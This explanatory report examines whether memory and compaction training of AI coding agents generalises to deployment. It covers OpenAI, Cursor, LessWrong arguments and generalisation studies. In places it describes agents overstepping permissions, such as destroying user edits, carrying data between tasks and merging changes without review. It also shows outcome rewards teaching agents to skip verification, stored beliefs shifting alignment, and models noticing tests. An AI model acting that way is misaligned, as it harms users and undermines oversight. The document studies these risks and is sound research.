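OpenAI made a more direct claim about memory training in November 2025, when *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* described a new coding model as the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows through a process called compaction". In Codex, the model compacts its session each time it nears its context window limit, until the task is done. OpenAI reports that the model worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests.

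OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) repeats the claim in one sentence. OpenAI doesn't say what tasks it used to train compaction, how many windows an episode spanned, or whether any episode began with a summary from earlier work. The card gives more detail about another part of the training. Codex models had tended to destroy edits that users made while the agent was working. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them in place.

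The evidence on whether compaction helped is mixed. OpenAI credits it for much of the model's improvement on cybersecurity tests, where commands produce long logs, and allowed up to ten context windows in those evaluations. Three outside groups found less:

- METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, had access to compaction software but did not find that the model did significantly better with it than with METR's usual setup.
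- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, repeated its evaluation with compaction wherever an attempt had exceeded 100,000 tokens. Performance improved slightly overall, but some settings got worse.
- Irregular, a security company, lacked the time to experiment much with compaction. In its tests the model solved 26 of 41 challenges, compared with 29 for the older GPT-5.

These groups had limited time, and compaction can't help much on a task that fits in one window. Apollo's comparison is the most useful of the three because Apollo kept the model the same and tested only long tasks. OpenAI's own comparison with the previous model, GPT-5.1-Codex, is harder to interpret because the new model ran at a higher reasoning effort. The new model scored 79.9 percent on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming tasks, up from 66.3 percent for the previous model.

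### Cursor's account of training on summaries

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, published a fuller description in March 2026, in Cassano and Rush's *Training Composer for longer horizons*. Cursor trains its model, Composer, in the same harness (the program around the model) that customers use. Composer works until its context reaches a fixed length. The harness then inserts a request for a summary, and Composer thinks about what to keep before writing one. Composer resumes work from the summary and some additional information, including the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of summaries so far.

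A training episode can contain several of these stretches, and every token in it, including the summary tokens, receives the final reward. MemAgent assigns credit in much the same way, so Cursor's method should have the same trouble separating useful notes from useless ones.

Cassano and Rush tested the method on difficult programming tasks with the limit set at 80,000 and then 40,000 tokens. They compared it with a carefully tuned summary prompt that had nearly a dozen sections, ran to thousands of tokens, and produced summaries averaging more than 5,000 tokens. Composer needed little more than a request to summarize the conversation, and its summaries were about 1,000 tokens long. Cassano and Rush report that Composer's method led to half as much error from compaction. However, they don't say whether the same trained model was used in both conditions. If it was, the test favoured Composer's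 method because the model had practised only that format.

They also print a summary from a long task, which shows what a trained model passes on. A user had supplied the source code of the game Doom and a small emulator, and wanted a version of the game that would run on it. Over 170 turns, an early version of Composer found a solution, at one point reducing more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. The summary covers the goal, the fixes so far, the remaining fault and the next steps. The user hadn't asked for changes to the emulator, but the summary records that the agent rewrote how it handles memory, which solved a crash. An agent that reads only this summary has no way to tell whether the user would have agreed to that change.

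Cursor's disclosure covers summaries written within a single task. Episodes start from a prompt, as in most of the research systems. Cassano and Rush say only that the model often summarizes "multiple times" on hard examples. The developers of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 also trained it on compaction, using a method called CompactionRL.

### Newer interfaces at OpenAI

OpenAI later extended compaction training beyond its coding models. *Using GPT-5.4* describes GPT-5.4 as the company's first general-purpose model trained to support compaction. The document also mentions further training on specific tools but doesn't specify whether any are for memory.

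By September 2026, OpenAI was moving Codex to a different memory interface. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, each compaction can lose details such as why a fix failed. Codex therefore lets Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. This option was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks. The announcement presents it as a product feature and doesn't mention training Astra to use it. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, but doesn't discuss memory.

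An appendix added to the card on September 29 gives more detail on long-running work by dots, which are always-on agents that run on Astra and handle recurring jobs. In one test, an agent completed a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same environment. What the agent was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so. Moderate violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, occurred in 8.6 percent of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7 percent with ten. OpenAI found no severe violations in either case.

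Some of this increase would occur even if the longer history had no effect on the agent. If every task carried the same chance of a violation, and 8.6 percent of seven-task episodes contained one, then about 14 percent of twelve-task episodes would. The extra tasks alone could therefore explain about half of the increase. The rest may reflect the accumulated context, or chance.

In other tests, OpenAI varied how much simulated time the agent had, from four minutes to a year. It describes the one-year setting as "farther out of distribution" and notes that Astra spent less simulated time on its tasks in that setting. Developers rarely say publicly how a long-running condition compares with training. But the year existed only as a deadline and a clock the agent could consult, and the agent did not have a year's worth of notes.

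### What remains undisclosed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor have each said that they trained a model on some part of memory use. None of these statements describes the memories themselves in enough detail to judge coverage:

- **Variety.** They don't say which kinds of projects and notes appeared in training, or whether any notes were outdated, contradictory or wrong.
- **Length.** They don't say how many updates a training memory typically went through. Cursor's "multiple times" is the closest to a figure.
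- **Origin.** Cursor's summaries come from the model in training. Anthropic and OpenAI don't say whether the model, an earlier model, a person or a program wrote the memories. This would matter to the payment team after a change of model.

The companies may well have trained on a much wider range of memories than they describe, since they have commercial reasons to keep the details private. But no developer could list in advance every memory its customers will use. Anthropic, for example, lets customers replace the standard compaction prompt and influence what the agent writes to its memory files.

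### Why product gains can't show coverage

The gains reported for these products don't make up for the missing details. Let S(π, H, D) be the average score of policy π in harness H on a set of contexts D. Anthropic's 39 percent gain compares S(π, H₁, D) with S(π, H₀, D), where H₁ has the two features and H₀ doesn't. Because the policy is the same in both, the gain doesn't show whether, or how much, the model had practised with memory. Changing the harness alone can matter a great deal. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored very differently on one benchmark under two harnesses. Comparing a new model with an old one changes π, but usually changes other things too, such as reasoning effort in OpenAI's comparison.

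Even a clean comparison of two policies would produce an average, which can hide the cases that matter most. In an invented example, a developer tests a coding agent on 1,000 tasks, and it solves half of them without notes. In 980 tasks the notes are accurate and raise the success rate to 70 percent. In the other 20, a note is out of date, like the payment team's note about refund tests, and the success rate falls to 10 percent. With notes, the agent solves 686 + 2 = 688 tasks instead of 500, a gain of 38 percent. If training had taught it to recognize outdated notes and do as well on those 20 tasks as it would without notes, it would solve 696, a gain of 39 percent, and the developer would hardly notice the difference.

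To test coverage, a developer would have to keep the policy and harness fixed and change D, comparing memories like those in training with memories that differ in one respect. Outsiders can vary the memories, but they can't tell which ones are new to the model without knowing what the training contained.

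## The case that training covers the format but not the memories

Practice with memory files familiarises an agent with their format and teaches it to open, search and revise them. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that it is good evidence of how the agent will act after months on one project, when the files hold a mixture of notes that no training episode contained.

### Counting the possible memories

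The simplest argument for this view is arithmetic. Suppose an agent has a store of 1,000 notes, and a search step retrieves ten of them for each task. Ignoring their order, the number of possible sets is

C(1000, 10) = 1000! / (10! × 990!) ≈ 2.6 × 10^23

Suppose also that training consists of 12,800 episodes (say, 50 rounds of 256), each with a different set of notes. Together they cover about 5 × 10^-20 of the possible sets.

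Real training runs vary in size, but not by enough to matter here. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026), which trains an agent to look up old material with a plain text search, used 4,000 episodes, 70 percent of which dealt with a single question. Yu and colleagues ran the first stage of MemAgent's training for about 400 steps with batches of 256. If each item in a batch was a question with 16 attempts, the run included about 1.6 million attempts, and the fraction is still only 6 × 10^-18.

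However, there are just as many possible ordinary prompts. If each word of a 20-word request could be any of 1,000 common words, there would be 10^60 possible requests. Even if only one in 10^30 made sense, 10^30 would remain. If the number of possible notes were enough to stop training from covering them, chatbots couldn't answer new requests either, yet they do so all the time. Training still covers a new set of notes if that set resembles earlier ones in the features that drive behaviour.

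### When notes act together

The count becomes a problem only if the effect of a note depends on which other notes accompany it. Let y(S) measure what an agent does after reading a set of notes S, for instance how likely it is to ignore a failing test. It is always possible to write y as a sum:

y(S) = a_0 + Σ a_i + Σ b_ij + Σ c_ijk + ...

Here a_0 is the value with no notes, and a_i is what note i contributes alone. The term b_ij is what notes i and j contribute jointly beyond their separate effects, c_ijk is the further effect of notes i, j and k together, and so on up to groups of ten. If every term after a_i is zero, the notes act independently, and the trainer has only 1,000 effects to cover.

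Each episode with ten notes contains 45 pairs and 120 triples of notes, so one episode covers many cases. The table below assumes that training draws the notes at random.

| Largest group of notes that matters | Number of such groups | Average appearances of each group in 12,800 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Single notes | 1,000 | 128 |
| Pairs | 499,500 | 1.2 |
| Triples | about 166 million | 0.009 |
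| All ten together | 2.6 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^-20 |

If notes act independently, this training run is large enough. If pairs of notes matter, it is borderline, since about a third of the pairs never appear and many others appear only once. One appearance gives the model little to learn from when a single reward covers a whole episode. If triples matter, the run is too small, since more than 99 percent of them never appear.

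Three notes in the payment team's directory could interact in this way. The first is an instruction to ignore failures of the refund test. The second records the lead engineer's permission for the agent to merge small changes without review. The third records that the team has dropped its other tests for double payments because the refund test covers them. Together, these notes can let a change that charges customers twice reach the shop unchecked. Without the first note, the agent would pay attention to the refund test; without the second, an engineer would review the change; and without the third, the other tests would still exist.

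The agent in this example might follow each note exactly as it would if that note were the only one. That would be a mistake, because what it should do depends on all three notes together. The sceptic can therefore argue either that combinations of notes change an agent's behaviour in ways training didn't reveal, or that they require a change the agent fails to make.

There is some evidence that language models respond to combinations of parts of their input. *SPEX* (2025) presents a method that hides different parts of an input and uses the changes in the model's output to work out which parts act together. In a test on the sentiment of a text, it picked out "never fails", in which two negative words make a positive phrase. According to a follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (2025), the original method needs about 20,000 runs of a model to find interactions among up to five parts of a 100-part input.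 There are around ten billion possible interactions, but the search is manageable because only a few matter. The follow-up also found that a larger interaction often comes with smaller ones among the same parts.

These findings support the premise that combinations matter, but they weaken the most pessimistic reading of the count. If few triples matter, and those that do usually also show up as interactions between pairs, training doesn't need to cover all 166 million. But the method finds interactions in one input by running the model on it thousands of times, so it can't tell a trainer which notes will interact in a project that hasn't started. The evidence also comes mainly from words and sentences in ordinary inputs, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) cautions that SPEX assumes interactions are sparse and has been tested on only a handful of datasets.

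"Never fails" also shows a gap in the counting argument. A model doesn't have to see every verb after "never", because negation works much the same way with all of them. Notes may interact according to rules too. An agent that learns the rule "a newer instruction overrides an older one on the same subject" can handle thousands of pairs of notes it has never seen. The numbers in the table are requirements only for a learner that treats each combination as a separate case. The sceptic therefore has to assume not only that combinations matter, but also that some important ones have effects that don't follow from any rule the agent has learned. Experiments that hold back certain combinations during training can test this.

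### Rewards for results, not conduct

Another argument for the sceptic's view holds even if each note affects the agent independently. Memory training rewards results, so a rising score shows that an agent has become more competent with memory, but not how it behaves while using it, such as whether it stays within its permissions, checks an instruction that may be out of date, or tells the user when two notes conflict.

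*Memory as Action* (2025) trains an agent to edit its own working context. The whole reward for an attempt is 1 for completing the task, −0.1 for exceeding 20,000 tokens of context or 40 steps, and 0 otherwise. A language model judges completion by comparing the final answer with a reference answer. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, all the summaries and searches in an episode share one advantage, with no separate reward for any of them. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) is closer to everyday coding work because its agents keep their memory in ordinary files, but it also trains on tasks with results that a program can verify.

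Such a reward can also discourage good conduct. In an invented example that uses the reward from *Memory as Action*, an old note gives the agent permission to change customer records, but the permission may no longer hold. In eight of 16 attempts, the agent first checks with a simulated user. Four of these succeed, earning 1 each, and four run out of steps, earning −0.1 each, for an average reward of 0.45. In the other eight, the agent relies on the note. Six succeed and two fail, earning 0, for an average of 0.75. The mean across all 16 attempts is 0.6, so the average advantage is −0.15 for checking and 0.15 for relying on the note. Training will therefore make the agent less likely to check, which will improve its score.

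The forum post *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes a similar point about training in general. It argues that general capabilities usually reduce the error that training tries to minimize, while alignment (a system's goals and conduct matching what people intend) usually doesn't. Training environments also contain bugs and mistaken labels and allow strategies nobody considered, so the behaviour that scores best may not be what the engineer intended.

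But developers also train conduct. OpenAI, for example, rewarded its Codex models for leaving a user's edits in place, and a developer that anticipated outdated permissions could reward agents for checking them. The argument must therefore also assume that conduct training in other situations doesn't carry over well to unusual memories.

The closest evidence for that assumption is indirect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to influence a model's conduct by training it on additional documents, some aligned and others misaligned. The choice of documents affected results on tests close to the training material. On chat tests further from that material, both kinds raised alignment by a similar amount, and on tests of agents, neither had a measurable effect. OpenAI describes these as early negative results and hopes that other versions will generalize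 better. The experiment doesn't concern memory or rewards for good conduct, but it is a reason not to assume that training that influences conduct in some contexts will do so in every context an agent meets.

### A stored belief can change what a goal requires

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Seth Herd (2025) gives a reason to expect that memory will affect conduct in particular. Herd worked for about two decades in a laboratory that built neural networks as models of the brain. His post on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, is about the route from language models to artificial general intelligence (AGI, systems with broadly human-level abilities), but its core argument also applies to simpler agents.

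Herd argues that companies will build agents that remember, because a worker who can't form new memories is hard to employ in most office jobs, and an agent that has solved a problem shouldn't have to solve it again. Such an agent has reason to store a conclusion only if the conclusion would affect what it does later. Most stored conclusions, such as which folder reports belong in, help the agent pursue the same goals more effectively, but a few change what those goals require. In Herd's example, an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and stores this as a belief. Its values are still the same in one sense, but it now applies them very differently.

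A more ordinary case could arise at the payment team. Suppose the agent has a firm rule never to delete a customer's saved card without asking. While cleaning up data, it notices that many accounts with no purchases in the past year belong to testers, and writes down that inactive accounts are test accounts. A later session deletes the cards on those accounts, including some that belong to real customers. The agent still follows its rule as it understands it, because it relies on the note and treats those customers as testers.

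One note is enough to cause this, so the problem doesn't depend on combinations. It is also hard to filter out, because a useful agent should record things like which accounts are test accounts. Herd thinks it will be difficult to separate learning that shifts alignment from learning that makes an agent more capable.

Herd's argument shows that such a change is possible, but he has little evidence of how often it happens. He mentions reports of ChatGPT claiming to be self-aware and wanting to survive, possibly with help from its memory feature, but says he hasn't studied them closely or tried to reproduce them. He wrote that the agents of early 2025 weren't competent enough to direct their own memory, but coding agents now write their own notes, so the situation he anticipated has partly arrived. He proposed testing the idea by giving agents memory in text-based virtual environments. In a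 follow-up, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals*, he reported that as of September 2025 he had found no experiment that directly studied what happens when models reason about their goals.

Commenting on Herd's first post, plex agreed with him and predicted that memory would be one of the main reasons most current alignment work fails on future systems. Herd replied that current methods remain useful because the agent still has a language model at its centre, but that "there's a gap they probably don't cover". Another commenter, Raphael Roche, wrote that ChatGPT seemed more intelligent, and appeared to share his values, as its memory file filled up. This is one user's impression, and the model could have learned what he liked to hear. A third commenter, gwern, concluded from reports about OpenAI's newer memory feature that it relied on ordinary retrieval and summaries and hadn't made a big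 impact. According to gwern, it either recalled something from another session or didn't, and it drew on only a few sessions at a time. If retrieval is that limited, fewer notes can affect the model together, though one influential note could still do harm.

As a remedy, Herd proposes training on a wider range of situations. In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, he compares the task to teaching a network to recognize forks. If the network is trained on forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is mostly within the range of the training examples, but none closely matches its number of tines. A fork with six resembles the examples in most respects but has more tines than any of them, and a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below, differs from them much more. Similarly, alignment training could include more kinds of decisions and more varied contexts for each.

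A commenter on that post objected that nobody knows which dimensions to broaden for a language model, and that covering even slightly more of such a large space would spread the training data far more thinly. For example, if ten yes-or-no features of a memory affect conduct, there are 1,024 combinations, and 12,800 episodes provide about 12 of each. With 20 features, there are more than a million combinations, and the same number of episodes would miss nearly all of them. Another commenter suggested that Anthropic had already tried similar broadening with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and got a model that was better at noticing tests. Herd agreed that the attempt seemed to have largely backfired. Invented memories could also make a model better at noticing tests if they look invented to it.

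### Losing control over what the agent learns from

In 2026, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of LessWrong posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, extended the argument to agents that keep learning after release. Herd is one of its seven authors, so the series isn't independent support for his view. It calls an agent a continual learner if the agent's weights, memory or tools undergo persistent updates during deployment.

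The post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* claims that developers will lose some control over how their models generalize. Before release, a company can choose the training environments, remove those that reward bad behaviour, and include enough material that teaches good conduct. After release, an agent learns from whatever it encounters on the job. The post compares this to a new phase of training whose objective is to do well at the job. It notes that workers who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and that salespeople often get better at manipulation. Its example from AI research is a system that learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

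The post also describes how a passing thought can become permanent. An agent may find that being helpful conflicts with being harmless and resolve this by ranking one above the other. Without memory, that ranking disappears when the chat ends. If the agent writes it to a memory file, the agent and any others that share the file will start their next sessions with the ranking in place.

For agents with text memory, the case is weaker than it first appears. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* counts files such as CLAUDE.md as an early form of continual learning, but it considers the risks much more severe when updates are hard to read and can move an agent arbitrarily far from the version the developer tested, as changes to weights can. People can read, edit or delete a text file. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later post in the series, hopes that future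 agents will resemble Claude Code in this respect. A disadvantage of text is that an agent can easily copy its files and pass on whatever they contain.

The point about who selects the contexts carries over to text memory. The developer fixes the policy π before release, but the user's work and the agent's own decisions determine the memory M_t that the policy later reads. In the 2026 conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan, who is outside the group, planned to discuss a related concern, that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single model that doesn't change. A model with text memory keeps the same weights, so those techniques still apply to the model, but it is less clear that their results apply to the model together with six months of files.

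Other researchers disagree about how far an agent's goals would move. *Perspectives on continual learning* reports a survey on an earlier draft of the series. Eight of nine respondents expected continually learning agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to cause significant drift in early agents capable of transforming the economy. One respondent saw less reason for an agent with a single, unified goal to change it through reflection. The sample is tiny, and the organizers call the survey low-effort. The series also concedes that agents may reflect only on strategies, or that alignment training may give them good enough motives to start with.

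A commenter on the safety post suggested that what an agent chooses to remember is probably a richer sign of its values than its outputs are, and harder to fake. If so, memory that takes an agent outside its training distribution may also help people notice when it has left.

### Which premises are empirical

Arithmetic or an example can establish some of the sceptic's claims, but others are about how trained agents behave. The counting argument depends on two claims about behaviour, that combinations matter and that agents fail on new ones. The arguments about conduct can succeed even if both of those claims are false.

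| Premise | Status | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible combinations of notes far outnumber training episodes | Arithmetic, for a store of this size | No experiment needed |
| Combinations of notes change what agents do | Empirical | Remove notes singly, in pairs and in threes from the same context, and compare the results |
| Agents trained on some combinations fail on others | Empirical | Hold back some combinations during training and test on those |
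| Memory rewards don't score conduct | True of the published rewards described here; unknown for most commercial models | Disclosure of the rewards |
| Conduct learned in ordinary contexts weakens when memories are unusual | Empirical | Give an agent the same task with ordinary and unusual notes |
| A stored belief can change what a goal requires | An example is enough to show that it is possible | No experiment needed |
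| Agents write such beliefs during normal work and later act on them | Empirical | Run agents over many sessions, then repeat the final task without the suspect notes |

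## The case that a general skill makes full coverage unnecessary

The counting argument applies to a learner that treats each combination of notes as a separate case. An agent that handles notes by rule needs far less training. Suppose it checks where each note came from, whether it is still true, and whether it is relevant to the task before acting on it. If the source can be a person, a tool or the agent's own inference, and the other two checks are yes-or-no, there are only 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of note. The 12,800 episodes in the earlier example, with ten notes each, would then contain more than 10,000 notes of each kind on average.

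Such a rule could catch the payment team's bad note in a project the agent had never seen. "Refund tests unreliable, ignore failures" has no engineer listed as its source and dates from before the move to the new server. Either fact is a reason to look into the failing test. The agent would also avoid the double charge that three notes combined to cause, even if that combination never appeared in training, because setting aside any one of them is enough to prevent it. If all three notes were accurate and current, checking each one wouldn't help, and the agent would need another rule, such as working out before each merge what would catch a mistake.

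People who take this view have to show that a limited set of training memories can teach such rules, even if current agents don't follow them.

### What the training sample must contain

Abstract tasks provide a proof that a small sample can be enough. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, consider tasks with T steps, where each step is one of D operations. There are D^T such tasks, but a learner can master all of them after training on

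n ≥ D ln(100DT)

tasks drawn at random. With ten steps and ten possible operations at each, that means 93 training tasks out of ten billion.

The number is so small because the learner only has to see every operation at every step, and each training task covers T of the DT pairs of operation and step. The chance that n random tasks all lack a given pair is (1 − 1/D)^n, which is at most e^(−n/D). The chance of missing at least one of the DT pairs is therefore at most DT · e^(−n/D), which equals 1 percent when n = D ln(100DT).

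The theorem requires that the training tasks be a uniform random sample and that the operations have distinguishable effects, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited examples for each training task. The learner also gets some worked examples of each new task before it has to perform, but an agent that opens an unfamiliar memory directory gets no examples of how to treat it. And the theorem shows only that some learner can generalize to new tasks, not that a language model trained by reinforcement learning will.

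Abedsoltan and colleagues also tested real networks on a puzzle in which a hidden rule picks two of ten bits and the answer is whether those two bits differ. There are 45 such rules. The network saw solved examples of one rule and had to answer a new case. Networks that answered directly did little better than chance on rules held back from training, however many others they had practised. Networks that wrote out intermediate steps became nearly perfect on the held-back rules once they had trained on enough of the others. But if the training rules were badly chosen, even these networks could train on almost all the rules and still fail on the rest.

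For memory, these results suggest four requirements:

- The right way to treat a note must depend on features such as source and age in the same way across projects.
- The agent must be able to find out those features. A note with no date and no author gives it little to check.
- Training must vary the features separately. If every outdated note in training is also a long one, an agent can score just as well by distrusting long notes.
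- The reward must favour agents that check, unlike the reward in the earlier example about customer records.

The third requirement is easy to miss because a failure doesn't show in the training score. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper, makes the general point that the same training data can fit both a solution that combines parts correctly and one that doesn't. Something besides the data has to lead the model to the correct one. According to the paper, the chance of finding it drops sharply as the number of unseen combinations grows.

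### Networks and new combinations of familiar parts

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier language benchmarks in which networks that had seen the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. The paper finds consistent evidence that networks represent information as combinations of parts, but suggests that they may do so only for combinations they have already seen.

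More recent experiments help explain why results on this question have varied so much. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to apply sequences of functions to short strings. Some networks learned only from the final output, while others also learned from each intermediate result. In one experiment, the functions were random substitutions of one letter for another, chosen so that no two sequences had the same overall effect. On the fifth of the sequences held back for testing, networks trained only on final outputs scored zero at every length from two functions to six. Networks also trained on intermediate results were nearly perfect.

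With more natural functions, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels, the first group of networks often seemed to generalize too. But sorting a word's letters and then keeping the vowels gives the same result as doing these in the opposite order, so a network that has learned one sequence can also produce the right answers for the other. When Pruthi and colleagues removed test sequences that had an equivalent in training, accuracy was close to zero. When every test sequence had one, accuracy was 70 to 80 percent. They found a similar pattern when they trained Llama 3 8B, a much larger pretrained model, to predict the output of computer programs. It improved mainly on functions that had another implementation in the training data, though they had less control over how those programs differed.

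A test of memory training may use memories that have entirely new wording but call for the same behavior that training rewarded. An agent could pass such a test without having learned a general skill. A harder test would use memories that together require something no training memory required.

The success of step-by-step networks is encouraging for agents that reason through their notes one at a time before acting. However, these networks also lost accuracy as functions moved to positions or neighbours that had been rare for them in training, and they did well only on sequences of about the length they had trained on. Training therefore still needs to cover the parts and the surroundings they appear in, but not every full combination. For example, if outdated notes in training always sat beside a newer correction, an agent might not recognize an outdated note that had no correction next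 to it.

Variety also seems to matter more than repetition. In image recognition, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that accuracy drops by 27 to 95 percent on unseen combinations, such as a familiar shape and colour never paired in training. The drops were smaller when training included more distinct values of each property, even with the same number of images. In theory, if a network represents a combination as the sum of its properties, seeing each value in two combinations is enough for it to handle unseen ones. Nobody has shown that a language model represents the source and age of a note this way.

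### Agents in environments they have not seen

Letters and shapes are far simpler than an agent's work. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5 models (3 and 7 billion parameters) in five text environments: WebShop, a simulated shop; SearchQA, where agents answer questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where they make items from the game Minecraft; ALFWorld, where they do household chores; and BabyAI, a grid world. They sampled eight attempts per task in training and averaged scores over eight attempts in testing.

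The skill carried over well between tasks in the same environment. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on hard tasks often gave better results. In ALFWorld, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 93.8 overall after training on hard tasks and 85.1 after training on easy ones. Starting with easy tasks and moving to hard ones worked best in most cases.

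Across environments, the gains were much smaller. The table gives the results for the 7-billion model.

| Training environment | Score there, before and after | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.6 to 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 31.2 to 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 33.6 to 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 26.6 to 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 67.0 to 88.8 | −3.2 |

The larger model gained an average of about 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere. The smaller model gained an average of 51 and 3.3 points, respectively. Across both models, 28 of the 40 scores in unseen environments rose and 12 fell.

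The individual cases are more informative than the averages. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because the agent learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training on BabyAI instead cut the score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list. Similarly, an agent trained with a memory interface that puts a warning beside every outdated note could come to depend on the warnings.

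Training in one environment after another worked surprisingly well. An agent trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9 from training on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score barely changed (86.5 to 86.3). Training on five environments in sequence gave results close to training on a mixture of all five. The order still affected scores in environments outside the training set. An agent trained on BabyAI and then on SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft than one trained in the opposite order. A developer can therefore add new kinds of memory tasks without necessarily losing what the model learned from earlier ones, but this extends coverage and doesn't remove the need for it.

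The errors are less encouraging for the idea that agents will learn to check. Xi and colleagues had another language model sort the failures, and in every setting more than 10 percent involved confirmation bias, meaning that trained agents were overconfident and skipped further verification. In WebShop, errors in keeping track of the situation or of earlier information made up 4.3 percent of failures for agents trained there and 21.9 percent for agents trained elsewhere. These environments rewarded results, so the agents had no separate incentive to verify anything.

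Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, ran a similar experiment at Meta and found mostly losses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in one environment at a time, for 150 steps and with three random seeds. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. The untrained model almost never succeeded in two of these, so they prepared two starting models. The first had 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop. The second had a supervised warm-up, imitating expert runs from SciWorld and its own runs from ALFWorld and WebShop. The second model's success rates, in percent, were as follows:

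| Training environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

All 12 rates in environments outside training fell. With the first starting model, four of six fell and the other two rose by less than two points. The other study found small average gains, and the results may differ because the starting models here had already been trained on some of the test environments, so their rates had further to fall.

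Liu and colleagues looked for features of a training environment that limit the damage to skills elsewhere. SciWorld and Sokoban did the least harm, followed by WebShop and then ALFWorld. Resemblance to the test environment explained little, since training on abstract Sokoban preserved more skill in SciWorld than training on ALFWorld's realistic chores did. The amount of information in each state and the complexity of planning fit the results better. State length, their measure of information, averaged 1,572 characters in ALFWorld and between 2,851 and 3,114 in the others. They measured planning complexity by the average number of steps in an attempt, counting failures as 50, which was 33.9 in WebShop and between 42.0 and 44.0 in the others. They acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish either pattern, but they did rule out the possibility that Sokoban did less harm only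 because the model learned less from it. With longer training on Sokoban, the in-domain gain reached 68 points, more than ALFWorld's 61, and the harm elsewhere was still smaller.

They then tested the first feature by adding irrelevant text to the states in half of the training attempts, such as the colour of a wall or a shopping page on a monitor in the room. The idea comes from domain randomization in robotics, where developers vary textures, lighting and physics in a simulator so that a robot will cope with the real world. The extra text raised 11 of 15 success rates in unseen environments. For the warmed-up model trained on WebShop, ALFWorld success rose from 17.0 to 25.8 percent. But 14 of the 15 rates stayed below those of the starting model, so randomization reduced the loss in performance but did not generally produce a skill that improved performance elsewhere.

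A memory trainer could easily copy this method by mixing irrelevant notes into each directory, which might well teach an agent to ignore them. The agent would get no practice with notes that are relevant but wrong, because Liu and colleagues chose additions that left the best action unchanged.

The warm-up made the skills it covered more durable but left others more fragile. After reinforcement learning on WebShop, success on ALFWorld, which the warm-up covered, fell from 25.8 to 10.8 percent without the warm-up and from 21.9 to 17.0 percent with it. Success on Sokoban, which the warm-up did not cover, rose slightly from 12.5 to 12.8 percent without it and fell from 14.1 to 9.0 percent with it. Even the model's own unfiltered runs were enough to protect a skill, so showing a model many kinds of memory before reinforcement learning might help preserve how it handles them, at some risk to how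 it handles the kinds left out.

Explicit reasoning had the largest effect. Without it, 13 of 17 reported success rates in unseen environments were lower. The warmed-up model trained on ALFWorld succeeded on WebShop 1.0 percent of the time without reasoning and 30.5 percent with it. (The paper gives the second figure as 17.8 in one place, which would still be a large gap.) Reasoning brought no consistent benefit in the training environment, where agents can succeed with shortcuts that work only there. The result fits the experiments with letters and bits, but these agents had reasoning either in both training and testing or in neither, so the comparison doesn't separate learning a better rule from having room to apply it.

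Reinforcement learning also can only strengthen behavior that an agent tries, so an agent that never checks a note can't learn that checking helps. In Chen, Zhu and colleagues' *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), training on unfamiliar puzzles made agents try a narrower range of solutions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on Sokoban rose from 16.3 to 25.6 percent for single attempts, but its chance of solving a puzzle at least once in eight attempts fell from 47.3 to 34.0 percent. When the researchers first taught the model to describe the board and predict the effects of its moves, these rates reached 59.8 and 69.5 percent.

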